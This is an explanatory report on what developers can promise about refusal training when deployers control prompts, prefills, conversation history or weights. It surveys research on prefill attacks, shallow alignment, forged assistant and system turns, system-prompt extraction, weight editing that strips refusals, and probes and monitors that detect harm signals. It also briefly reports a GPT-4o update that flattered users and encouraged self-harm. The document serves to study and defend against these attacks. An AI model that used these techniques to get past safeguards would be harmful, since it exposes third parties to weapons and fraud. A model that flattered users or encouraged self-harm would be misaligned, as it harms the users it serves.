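# What refusal training can promise when the deployer controls the entire context

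## What refusal training does and what a safety promise must state

Refusal training makes a language model likely to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. It is a form of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of chosen examples. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, counts refusal training among the most common safeguards against misuse, along with software that monitors conversations for harmful output.

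Companies often deploy models that another organisation trained. A company may build a customer-service assistant on a model that another firm hosts, or it may run a copy on its own servers. In both cases it controls much of the model's input, and on its own servers it can also alter the model. What the developer can promise about refusals therefore depends on how far the company can change them.

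### How a chat model arrives at a refusal

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. An answer of two hundred words takes a few hundred steps. At each step the model processes its whole context, which consists of the instructions, the earlier conversation, any results from tools, and the answer so far.

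Chat models receive this sequence divided into roles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, lists five: system messages from OpenAI, developer messages from the business that builds an application, user messages, tool results, and assistant messages, which are the model's own turns. The application assigns the roles. Software then joins the messages into one stretch of tokens with markers between them, and the model has learned through fine-tuning to treat text differently depending on the marker before it. The model has no other record of who wrote each message. OpenAI lets its business customers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that no model produced.

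Write x for the context when a request arrives, and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens of a possible answer. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Refusal training changes these factors. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and adjusts the model until refusals become probable after similar requests. The training data must also include harmless requests, because a model trained on refusals alone can drift towards refusing everything. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical method, training on refusals for harmful requests and helpful answers for ordinary instructions and for XSTest, a collection that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. A single number in the training objective sets the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Other developers have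 people or a second model rate the answers and train towards high ratings, which also shifts the probabilities. Each factor in the product depends on the tokens before it, so the opening of an answer influences the rest, and refusal training tends to have much of its effect on the first few tokens.

Researchers can observe the shift directly. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, that scores refusal before the model has written anything. The score is the average log-probability of a few words that typically open a refusal, minus the average for words that typically open a helpful answer. A high score means the model is more likely to open with a refusal than with a helpful answer. The score covers only wording, and a completed answer can be harmful whatever its first word is.

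Refusal training lowers the probability of a harmful answer but does not bring it to zero. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 95 times in 100 and each attempt is independent. Someone who asks ten times then has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000, the chance over ten attempts is about 0.1%, so repetition mainly works against weak refusals. In AISI's July 2026 evaluation, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past these weak refusals by retrying the tasks a small number of times.

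The model calculates the probabilities from the context in successive stages called layers, of which Qwen3-1.7B has 28. Each layer applies weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model runs. Qwen3-1.7B has about 1.7 billion of them. Each layer turns a list of numbers for every token into a new list, and these intermediate numbers, called activations, last only as long as the computation needs them. Refusal training changes the weights, so a harmful request produces different activations and, in the end, a different answer. The same calculation produces both refusals and answers, with no separate component that inspects the request and blocks the answer. Much of the difference between refusing and answering lies along a single direction in the activations, which makes that direction a convenient target for anyone with access to the model's internals.

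The model's knowledge also remains in the weights. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* when they tested models on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. They compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token and took the most probable letter as the model's choice, which gives a valid answer even when the most likely response is a refusal.

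### The four parties

The developer trains the model. The deployer runs it or builds a service on it, and the end user types into that service. Third parties do none of these things but may be harmed by what the model helps someone do, as fraud victims are. This report counts business customers as deployers, though OpenAI calls them "developers" and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls them "operators".

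Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its public account of how Claude should behave, assigns roles such as operator and user by a party's place in the conversation, so a programmer who builds an app and then uses it is both. Operators normally write the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, and can insert text elsewhere in the conversation. They must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and by doing so they take responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. The model cannot verify any of this from within the conversation. OpenAI points out that the model cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the business customer, or what that user can see.

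Third parties are in the weakest position. They have not agreed to any terms and may not appear in the context, yet a promise that a model will not help with a biological weapon is mostly meant to protect them.

Developers try to protect refusals with rules that rank above the deployer's instructions. Neither business customers nor users can override OpenAI's highest-ranking rules, which are mostly prohibitions. OpenAI trains its models to follow this ranking, but *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why they do not yet fully match the Model Spec, including that training cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. A model may also give the right answers during training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

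### The terms of a promise

"The model refuses harmful requests" is too vague to test. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to turn such statements into requirements. If a usage policy forbids malicious cyberattacks, for example, the requirement is that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. Developers should also state which attackers they considered and what they assumed, document their evidence, and retest regularly because new attacks keep appearing. When someone else deploys the model, a meaningful safety promise must state at least four things: the property that will hold, the deployer's powers, the attacker's budget, and the evidence.

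Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, fill in all four for an imaginary company with a hosted assistant. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The property is that the assistant does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a set threshold. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The attacker has the power to send the assistant any input, but has no other access to the model or the software around it. The evidence comes from a red team, people whom the company pays to defeat its safeguards. For each member of the team, the company plots hours spent against harmful requests fulfilled. It grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.

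Refusal training is one of six safeguards in this design. The others are identity checks, classifiers that screen requests and answers, account bans, rewards for reported attacks, and rapid repair. The argument holds only while every safeguard it relies on stays in place. Clymer and colleagues exclude models with public weights from the argument.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's own answer. Which model is safer therefore depends on whether the attacker can write the system prompt or prefill the answer. The number of attempts matters just as much, because an attacker's success rate means little without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), tests showed that sophisticated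 attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

Evidence usually comes as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. The rate is only as reliable as the judgments about which answers are harmful. AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not reflect the real risk, since the information it gives could be wrong or useless to a novice.

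### Five kinds of promise

Developers can promise five things about misuse: default behaviour, a minimum cost of misuse, a capability limit, detection, and the ability to withdraw access. Refusal training supports the promise of default behaviour and can contribute to the minimum cost, but the other three require other measures.

Default behaviour is what the model does when people use it as the developer shipped it. Anthropic described this behaviour in July 2026, when it reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and rarely refused benign ones. Such results describe ordinary use well but provide little evidence of how the model responds to a determined attacker. Default behaviour is also specific to one version of a model and one set of rules, both of which change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, for example, record a further revision of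 the Model Spec in August 2026.

A provider can promise that undoing a safeguard takes at least a stated amount of skill, data or computing. AISI has published figures that show what such a promise might look like. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a wide range of harmful requests. Against the first, an expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to get answers on biological misuse. Against the second, experts needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. This roughly fortyfold increase came after several companies added several layers of protection, so it cannot all be attributed to refusal training. Once someone publishes a seven-hour attack, the next person may need only minutes, and the promise then depends on how fast the provider fixes the weakness.

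Refusals are much easier to remove with access to the weights. AISI found that basic techniques can remove them from open models with few resources. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that tamper resistance can at best make the work sufficiently onerous. On that view, a safeguard inside an open model can guarantee at most that removing it takes some minimum amount of work, and the useful question is how much.

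A capability limit is a promise that the model cannot do something well, even when it is willing. The literature on safety cases treats this as a separate line of argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates an inability case, which rests on what the model cannot do, from a case that rests on protective measures around a capable model. It adds that someone who obtains the weights may be able to get around many of those measures. Dombrowski and colleagues put the two factors into one estimate:

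effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy on dangerous subjects × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

A hypothetical model that answers 70% of the technical questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.035, the product of the two rates. If an attacker raises compliance to 95%, the score rises to 0.665, although the model has learned nothing new. Refusal training lowers compliance, which an attacker can restore. A capability limit lowers accuracy on the technical questions, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This is harder to reverse but not always permanent. In October 2026, AISI judged such filtering effective and selective in open protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

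Detection means the provider will notice misuse, and withdrawal means it can then suspend a customer or take the model offline. Both depend on outside safeguards such as logs, classifiers and account checks. Developers report on these separately from the model's own conduct, as Anthropic did for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models in September 2026. Casper and colleagues contrast two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosted. Outside evaluations found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it had made the weights public, and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month.

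### Who holds which power

How much of a refusal survives depends on which of six powers the deployer has: writing the system prompt, earlier turns, or the start of the answer, changing activations or weights, and switching outside safeguards on or off. With a hosted API, the deployer only sends requests, while the provider runs the model and keeps several of these powers. A self-hosting deployer runs the model on machines it controls, either under a private licence or with open weights, which are parameters that anyone may download.

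| Power | Hosted API | Self-hosted, private licence | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Deployer; the provider can add its own instructions | Deployer | Anyone who runs a copy |
| Earlier turns | Deployer, if the provider accepts histories it cannot vouch for | Deployer | Anyone who runs a copy |
| Start of the answer | Deployer, if the provider allows it | Deployer | Anyone who runs a copy |
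| Activations | Provider | Deployer | Anyone who runs a copy |
| Weights | Provider; the deployer has indirect influence if it can order fine-tuning | Deployer | Anyone who runs a copy |
| Outside safeguards | Provider; the deployer can add more | Deployer, within its contract with the developer | Anyone who runs a copy, for that copy only |

A private licensee can technically do everything that the public can do with open weights, but the developer knows who the licensee is and can hold it to a contract. An open model may pass through many hands and several countries, and Casper and colleagues note that this makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm.

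The row for weights makes the line between hosted and downloadable models look sharper than it is. Dombrowski and colleagues treat changes to weights and activations as threats only to open-weight models. But some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer sends examples and the provider adjusts a copy of the model. This gives the customer some of the provider's power to change the weights. Several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite used such services.

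### Malicious, careless and cooperative deployers

A developer also has to say what kind of deployer it has in mind, because the same model supports different promises against different deployers. A malicious deployer wants the harmful answers and uses every power available. Over a hosted API, the provider can still detect the misuse and close the account. If the deployer has the weights, nobody is monitoring the use, and the developer can promise only a cost floor or a capability limit. Such a deployer might work with very little data. The Safety Gap Toolkit's dataset for deliberately removing safeguards has just 51 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer.

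A cooperative deployer leaves the refusals alone, keeps the classifiers running and reports problems. In this case the threat comes from end users, who usually control only their own messages, and refusal training does the job it was designed for. Filters that a developer ships with an open model are useful to this deployer, even though a malicious deployer could easily disable them.

A careless deployer can do damage unintentionally. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the examples are benign, so a firm that adapts a model to its own documents may lose safeguards in the process. Dombrowski and colleagues also test this case, using sets of 50 and 1,000 examples in which every answer is safe. The developer's published refusal rates no longer describe the altered model, and the deployer will not know whether refusals have weakened unless it repeats the tests. If it then publishes the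 model or offers it as a service, malicious users benefit from the lost refusals without having to remove any safeguards themselves.

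## Writing the start of the model's answer

A deployer who uses prefill writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues as if it had generated them itself. On a self-hosted model, this takes a few lines of code and no change to the request, the system prompt or the weights. Prefill also replaces the part of the answer where refusal training has most of its effect.

### What prefill does to the probabilities

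With a prefill, the deployer fixes the first k tokens of the answer, written ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, and the model starts at token k + 1:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The symbol ~ means the model draws the token at random from the distribution on the right, and x is still the context up to the start of the answer. The first k factors drop out of the product that gives the probability of a whole answer, so it no longer matters how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself.

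Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request with a compliant opening only once in a thousand times, and that 95% of those openings lead to a harmful answer. The probability of a harmful answer by this route is 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095, or about 1 in 1,050. Someone who could only repeat the request would need about 730 attempts for an even chance of success. A deployer who writes the compliant opening has a 95% chance on the first attempt, without changing the model, because refusal training had lowered only the probability that the model would write that opening itself.

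If training had also taught the model to break off partway, so that only 5% of compliant openings led to a harmful answer, prefill would succeed 5% of the time. The protection a developer can promise against prefill therefore depends on how far into the answer the training reaches.

### Shallow alignment

In most models, safety training changes the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of its answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this problem shallow alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They studied Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models that each come in a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a chat version with refusal training. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

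The chat models' refusals tended to open in the same few ways. Llama's began with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of cases. Qi and colleagues then prefilled the base models' answers with a refusal phrase. This reduced the Llama base model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and the Gemma base model's from 85.4% to as little as 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a passage that begins with a refusal usually goes on refusing. Training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely.

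To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the team fed harmful answers to both versions of each model and compared their predictions at every position t. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero where two distributions agree and grows as they differ:

Dₜ = Σᵥ P_chat(v | x, h₁…hₜ₋₁) × log [ P_chat(v | x, h₁…hₜ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, h₁…hₜ₋₁) ]

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the tokens of the harmful answer, and v runs over the vocabulary. For both models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model that had never learned to refuse. As a result, when Llama-2-7B-Chat was prefilled with five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with forty tokens this rose to 57.0%. Hosted models were exposed too, because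 Anthropic then let its customers use prefill to steer Claude. Providers have since begun to withdraw the feature.

Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to the training data. People who write example refusals do not start with half of a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's own answers, does not correct this, because once those answers nearly always open with a refusal, the model rarely produces the later part of a harmful answer and so is rarely penalised for it.

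*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why the later tokens of a refusal contribute little to training. Training adjusts the weights in proportion to the gradient of a loss, usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The gradient with respect to that token's raw score is −(1 − p). Its size is 0.01 for a token the model already predicts with probability 0.99, and 0.99 for a token it predicts with probability 0.01. A base model that has read the first words of a refusal can predict much of the rest, so the later tokens produce small gradients.

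Their theorem assumes that, beyond some position, the base model gives every next token in the training answers a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of its probabilities at those positions is then smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the raw scores. If the training steps are small enough, the model's predictions at those positions stay close to the base model's throughout training. Real models do not strictly meet the assumption. In the Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the probability of the exact next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled nearer to one half than to 1. The theorem therefore explains why training favours early tokens but does not predict how strongly. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points to a further cause: early tokens influence every later prediction, so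 the weights that shape them receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

### Training the model to recover

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues proposed training the model to recover after starting a harmful answer. Each example consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The text reads oddly because it switches to a refusal partway through an instruction, and people would hardly ever write it unprompted. The researchers used 256 such examples. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They also mixed in harmless instructions, paired with the model's original answers.

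On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate of a five-token prefill fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of a forty-token prefill from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate against an older model in a standard helpfulness comparison fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, the model had been trained on prefills of this kind and length.

Lyu and colleagues tested attacks that differ from the training examples. They let the answer begin with a genuine refusal and inserted a short harmful passage at a random later point. They also trained a version of the model to recover from such insertions, placing each training passage where the model was most likely to continue harmfully. All the training passages were 50 tokens long. The table gives the attack success rates for passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

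| Further training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Prefill, 25 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens | Later insertion, 25 tokens | Later insertion, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from later insertions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on harmful openings helped against both attacks, but much less when the harmful text came later. Both kinds of recovery training worked less well against prefills longer than the training passages.

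Longer prefills weaken refusals further. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave a recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 9B the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. It refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, while the ordinary chat version almost never refused. Fine-tuning can also remove much of this protection by accident. After 50 steps of training on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained model's refusal rate under a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%.

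Newer methods extend the effect further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer becomes after training. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction in log-probability rose from 3.3 to 9.0. These are natural logarithms, so a reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and a reduction of 9.0 makes it about 8,000 times less likely.

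*Self-ReSET* (2026) applies recovery training to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and uses each model's own unsafe reasoning as the prefill. The training raised Qwen3-8B's safety scores from between 3 and 8 out of 100 to between 81 and 88 across all prefill lengths. A smaller DeepSeek model trained the same way scored 75 with short prefills but only 40 when the prefill was a complete unsafe chain of reasoning. Results also vary widely between models with fail-closed training, which aims to keep refusals working when part of the refusal mechanism fails. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, this training cut the average success rate of prefill attacks across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate for Llama3-8B stayed above 83%.

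A developer can therefore promise that a particular model resists prefills of the kind and length it was tested on. But the deployer chooses the prefill after training ends and can pick one the developer did not test.

### How well open models resist

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) carried out the largest study of such choices at the time, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tested 50 open models from six providers on 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared 23 kinds of opening, which they call strategies, in five variants each. A language model with its refusals removed wrote most of the 115 openings, so the attack requires little skill.

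Two other models then scored how much each answer would help someone cause harm, from 0 to 1. An answer counted as a success only if both scores were at least 0.8. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests for which the most effective strategy worked in at least one of its five variants. The any-strategy rate is the share for which at least one of the 115 openings worked. For comparison, the team also sent each request 115 times without any prefill.

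| Model | No prefill, 115 attempts | Best strategy | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-2507 Instruct, 235B | 0.6% | 87.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prefill in its reasoning | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |

The any-strategy rate is more relevant for a deployer with its own copy of the model, because nobody limits the number of attempts. It came close to 100% for nearly every recent large model. The first column also matters, because refusals in DeepSeek-R1 were so weak that simple repetition defeated most of them, and prefill added only 16 points. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which builds its prefills on the same 23 strategies, corrects for this by subtracting the rate of compliance without prefill. The difference isolates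 the effect of the attack, but the risk to a potential victim depends on the total rate.

Across six leading models, starting the answer with a bland, general agreement to help worked for 19.6% of requests on average, compared with 73.7% for the best strategy. A developer who tests only that obvious opening will overestimate how well a model resists.

Some reasoning models were more resistant, with qualifications. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of Qwen, DeepSeek and several other models, successful attacks typically produced the harmful material in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. The researchers count such attacks as successful because whoever runs the model can read the reasoning, although an end user shown only the final answer would see a refusal.

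OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mostly rejected the request while it was still reasoning, but when the prefill bypassed the reasoning stage, the any-strategy rate rose to at least 99%. Bypassing reasoning also made the model worse at difficult problems. With almost all strategies, its accuracy on a mathematics test fell by 10 to 54 points from 96.2%. An opening tailored to the model had a 92.2% attack success rate and lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points. Loss of reasoning ability is also a weak safeguard when a harmful request mainly asks for facts.

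The figures for Qwen3-Next Thinking depend heavily on the scoring rule. Its best-strategy rate was 32.4% when both judges had to agree, but 87.7% under one judge alone and 97.2% under the other. A tailored opening raised the two-judge figure to 54.8%, and to 83.8% when the attackers also cut the reasoning short.

Larger models were no safer. Within most families the any-strategy rate was similar at every size, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family it rose from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion. Since larger models generally know more, the same compliance rate makes them more dangerous in practice.

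Prefill also came close to what an attacker can achieve by editing refusals out of the weights. Edited versions of the two Qwen3-Next models and GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful answers to between 78% and 98% of the requests. A judge model usually rated the edited versions' answers as better for Qwen and the prefilled answers as better for GPT-OSS.

The study relied on automated judges, did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, and left out highly technical requests. Newer models are also vulnerable to prefill. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, November 2026) tested small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 on three sets of harmful requests. Without prefill, at most 5% of the requests produced harmful answers. A short fixed prefill raised this to 64–89%, and prefilling 500 tokens of a harmful answer raised it to 83–94%.

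### The harm signal survives

A model might comply because the prefill erases its internal signs that a request is harmful, or because those signs remain but no longer affect the answer. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) investigated this in four small open models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters). Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations at the last token of the request, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe outputs a score between 0 and 1.

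On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short compliant prefill cut refusals from 100% to 3%. The requests that the model now answered still had an average probe score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. In the other three models, the answered requests had average scores between 0.91 and 0.98. The models' design guarantees part of this result, because activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. A prefill comes after the request, so it cannot change the activations at the request's tokens. The experiment also shows that the signal is strong even for requests that the model goes on to answer.

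Kwon then looked for the point at which refusal fails. In one experiment, Kwon added the harm signal back into the activations at chosen positions of a short answer, including the prefill. Adding it over the first half restored refusals to 42%, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at the first position alone restored 9%. The effect is real but partial, since a random signal of equal size restored 14% in a closely related test. For a fuller intervention, Kwon took the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied, and added that difference during the first half of the answer. This brought refusals back to 74% on requests not used to calculate the difference, while a random change restored none.

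Kwon next tested the role of attention, the mechanism through which the computation at one token draws on earlier tokens. When Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the prefill, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention to other text instead, the refusal rate was 1%.

Kwon repeated the test on the base version of the model, which has no refusal training for a prefill to defeat. The same block cut the share of answers with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the comparison block left it at 64%. In a 7-billion-parameter base model, the share fell from 68% to 30%. Prefill therefore seems to work mainly because language models tend to continue the text in front of them. Lyu and colleagues base their theorem on the same tendency. Developers cannot simply train it away, because models need it to stay on topic and write coherently.

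The evidence comes mostly from small models and one dataset, AdvBench. Kwon ran the full set of interventions on only two models. Larger models may resist better, since Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of the requests under the same prefill. The probe is also sensitive to wording. Its average score was 0.97 for harmful requests from AdvBench but only 0.49 for differently phrased ones from another collection.

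Yang and colleagues tracked the signals from the request into the answer, using a different technique on somewhat larger models. The harm and refusal signals both weakened as the prefill grew longer. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to its usual level for harmless requests, but the harm signal remained above that level and stayed detectable while the model wrote the rest of the answer.

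### Who can act on the signal

Software that runs alongside the model can still detect harmful answers from the model's activations. Zhang and colleagues' method periodically inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn and reads the activations there with a probe. It stopped nearly all harmful continuations, even after prefills of 2,500 tokens, and rarely interrupted harmless answers. After 1,000 steps of the kind of benign fine-tuning that had ruined recovery training, it still stopped over 99% of 100-token prefill attacks.

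Yang and colleagues instead record the harm and refusal signals before the prefill begins and strengthen the refusal signal whenever it falls too low. This reduced the success rate of 500-token prefills to at most 2.5% on three models, but the rate on a fourth, Qwen3-8B, was still 11.5% on one test set.

Both defences work only while someone keeps them running. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee safety when the end user controls the deployment, because the user can modify the model or switch off the checks. A provider that runs the model itself can read the harm signal and stop the answer, even if the customer wrote the opening. A cooperative deployer that hosts the model itself can do the same to protect others from its users. If a malicious deployer runs the model, only that deployer can act on the harm signal.

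Kwon points out a further limit of monitors that read only the request. Attacks that alter the text before the answer can weaken the signal these monitors depend on, although prefill can't, because it leaves the request unchanged.

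## Rewriting the conversation the model sees

In transcript editing, the deployer alters or invents turns that come before the user's request, including turns the model supposedly wrote, whereas prefill changes only what follows the request. Many hosted APIs allow transcript editing without any special feature, because the deployer sends the whole conversation with every API call.

### Why the caller supplies the history

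A language model keeps no memory between requests. When a user asks a follow-up question, software has to put the earlier messages back into the context, or the model will treat the question as the start of a new conversation. Many chat APIs are stateless, meaning they leave that job to the caller. The deployer's software stores the conversation and sends all of it with each request, and the provider's server returns the next turn. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) attributes this design to scalability and efficiency, since storing every user's conversations would cost the provider a lot.

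Deployers have ordinary reasons to send assistant turns that the model never wrote. They may hand a conversation from one model to another, or add a few sample exchanges to show what a good answer looks like. Unless the provider keeps or signs a record of the model's replies, its server cannot distinguish these turns from forged ones.

Training also does little to teach the model to check whether earlier turns are genuine. In *Dialogue Injection Attack*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that developers typically compute the training loss only on the final response. The earlier turns serve only as input, and the model learns to write a good next turn after them.

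### What invented turns achieve

Russinovich and Salem of Microsoft gave models a short invented exchange in which the model seemed to have already started discussing a forbidden subject. The method needs no clever wording and almost no computing. They tested it on 18 models with 11 tasks, which ranged from a profane rant to a recipe for a poison. They made five attempts at each task, counted it as a success if any attempt worked, and checked the outputs by hand. Both Llama 3.1 models complied with all 11 tasks, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 complied with six, and only the two Llama 2 models refused every task.

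The study does not report how often the same models complied without the forged history. They might have done some of the milder tasks anyway, such as describing a fight, but this is less likely for the recipes for drugs and poisons. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

Meng and colleagues tested forged dialogues on ten models. With ten queries per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 89% of AdvBench requests and GPT-4o to 82%. One of their two methods recreates prefill inside the history, so a provider that withdraws prefill but still accepts invented turns leaves much of the weakness in place. A caller with API access can set the earlier turns directly. On a chat website, a user who knows the markers that separate turns may be able to forge turns by typing those markers into an ordinary message, if the service does not filter the markers out.

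Developers can train a model against known attacks, but the protection may not carry over to forged histories. Meng and colleagues found that two older attacks, which rely on elaborate wording in a single message, lost 67% and 99% of their success between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the Microsoft study, resistance to forged histories fell from complete to none between the same two models.

### End users who can forge history

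A deployer can accidentally give this power to its end users. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 plugins that website owners, many of them small businesses, use to add a chatbot to their site. More than 10,000 sites used them. Eight of the plugins, which ran on about 8,000 of those sites, have the visitor's browser send back the conversation history with each message and don't check whether the visitor has changed it. A visitor can therefore invent chatbot turns and, in seven of the eight plugins, system messages.

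The researchers asked 300 live chatbots to reveal their system prompts. A plain request worked on 1% of them, a forged chatbot turn on 55%, and a forged system message on 56%. They then simulated a shop's chatbot with 11 commercial models and tried to make it write computer code, a task unrelated to its job. The table shows how often they succeeded, by where they placed the instruction.

| Shop's system prompt | Visitor's own message | Forged chatbot turn | Forged system message |
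|---|---|---|---|
| No strict limits | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| General limits on other tasks | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Explicit ban on coding | 0% | 15% | 24% |

The last column covers only the five OpenAI models, because the others accept just one system message. Stricter system prompts stopped visitors who could write only their own messages, but protected much less against forged turns. They did not help at all against the researchers' attempts to misuse a messaging tool connected to the chatbot. Those attempts succeeded in 37% to 38% of runs even when made through the visitor's own message.

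Writing a few lines of code harms nobody, so these figures measure how well a chatbot keeps to its deployer's instructions and give little direct evidence about dangerous requests. They still show that a developer cannot assume that end users control only their own messages. The deployer may not notice forged histories, since none of the affected plugins showed them in their dashboards. After Kaya and colleagues reported the problem, the maker of the most widely used plugin fixed it. The second most used plugin now logs a warning but still accepts forged histories.

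### How a model tells who is speaking

Even when an application protects the markers between turns, the model may rely more on style than on those markers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking largely from how a text sounds, which the paper calls role confusion.

To measure which role a model assigns to text, the researchers took passages of web text, wrapped each one in the markers of five different roles, and trained a probe to read the role from the model's activations. Because the wording was the same in every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening. For the passages in which the model had reasoned before answering, the probe gave an average probability of 85% to the reasoning role. The average was 83% with all the markers removed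 and 85% with the entire conversation marked as the user's words, so the style of the text alone produced the same internal pattern as the marker.

The researchers also tested refusals by adding invented reasoning to 313 harmful requests. The text imitated the style of the target model's own reasoning and concluded that the request was acceptable. Six OpenAI models that had complied with at most 4% of the plain requests complied with about 60% on average when this reasoning was added. The rate ranged from 17% for the most resistant GPT-5 model to over 80% for o4-mini and the two open GPT-OSS models. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, as absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when another model rephrased the same arguments without the target model's style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

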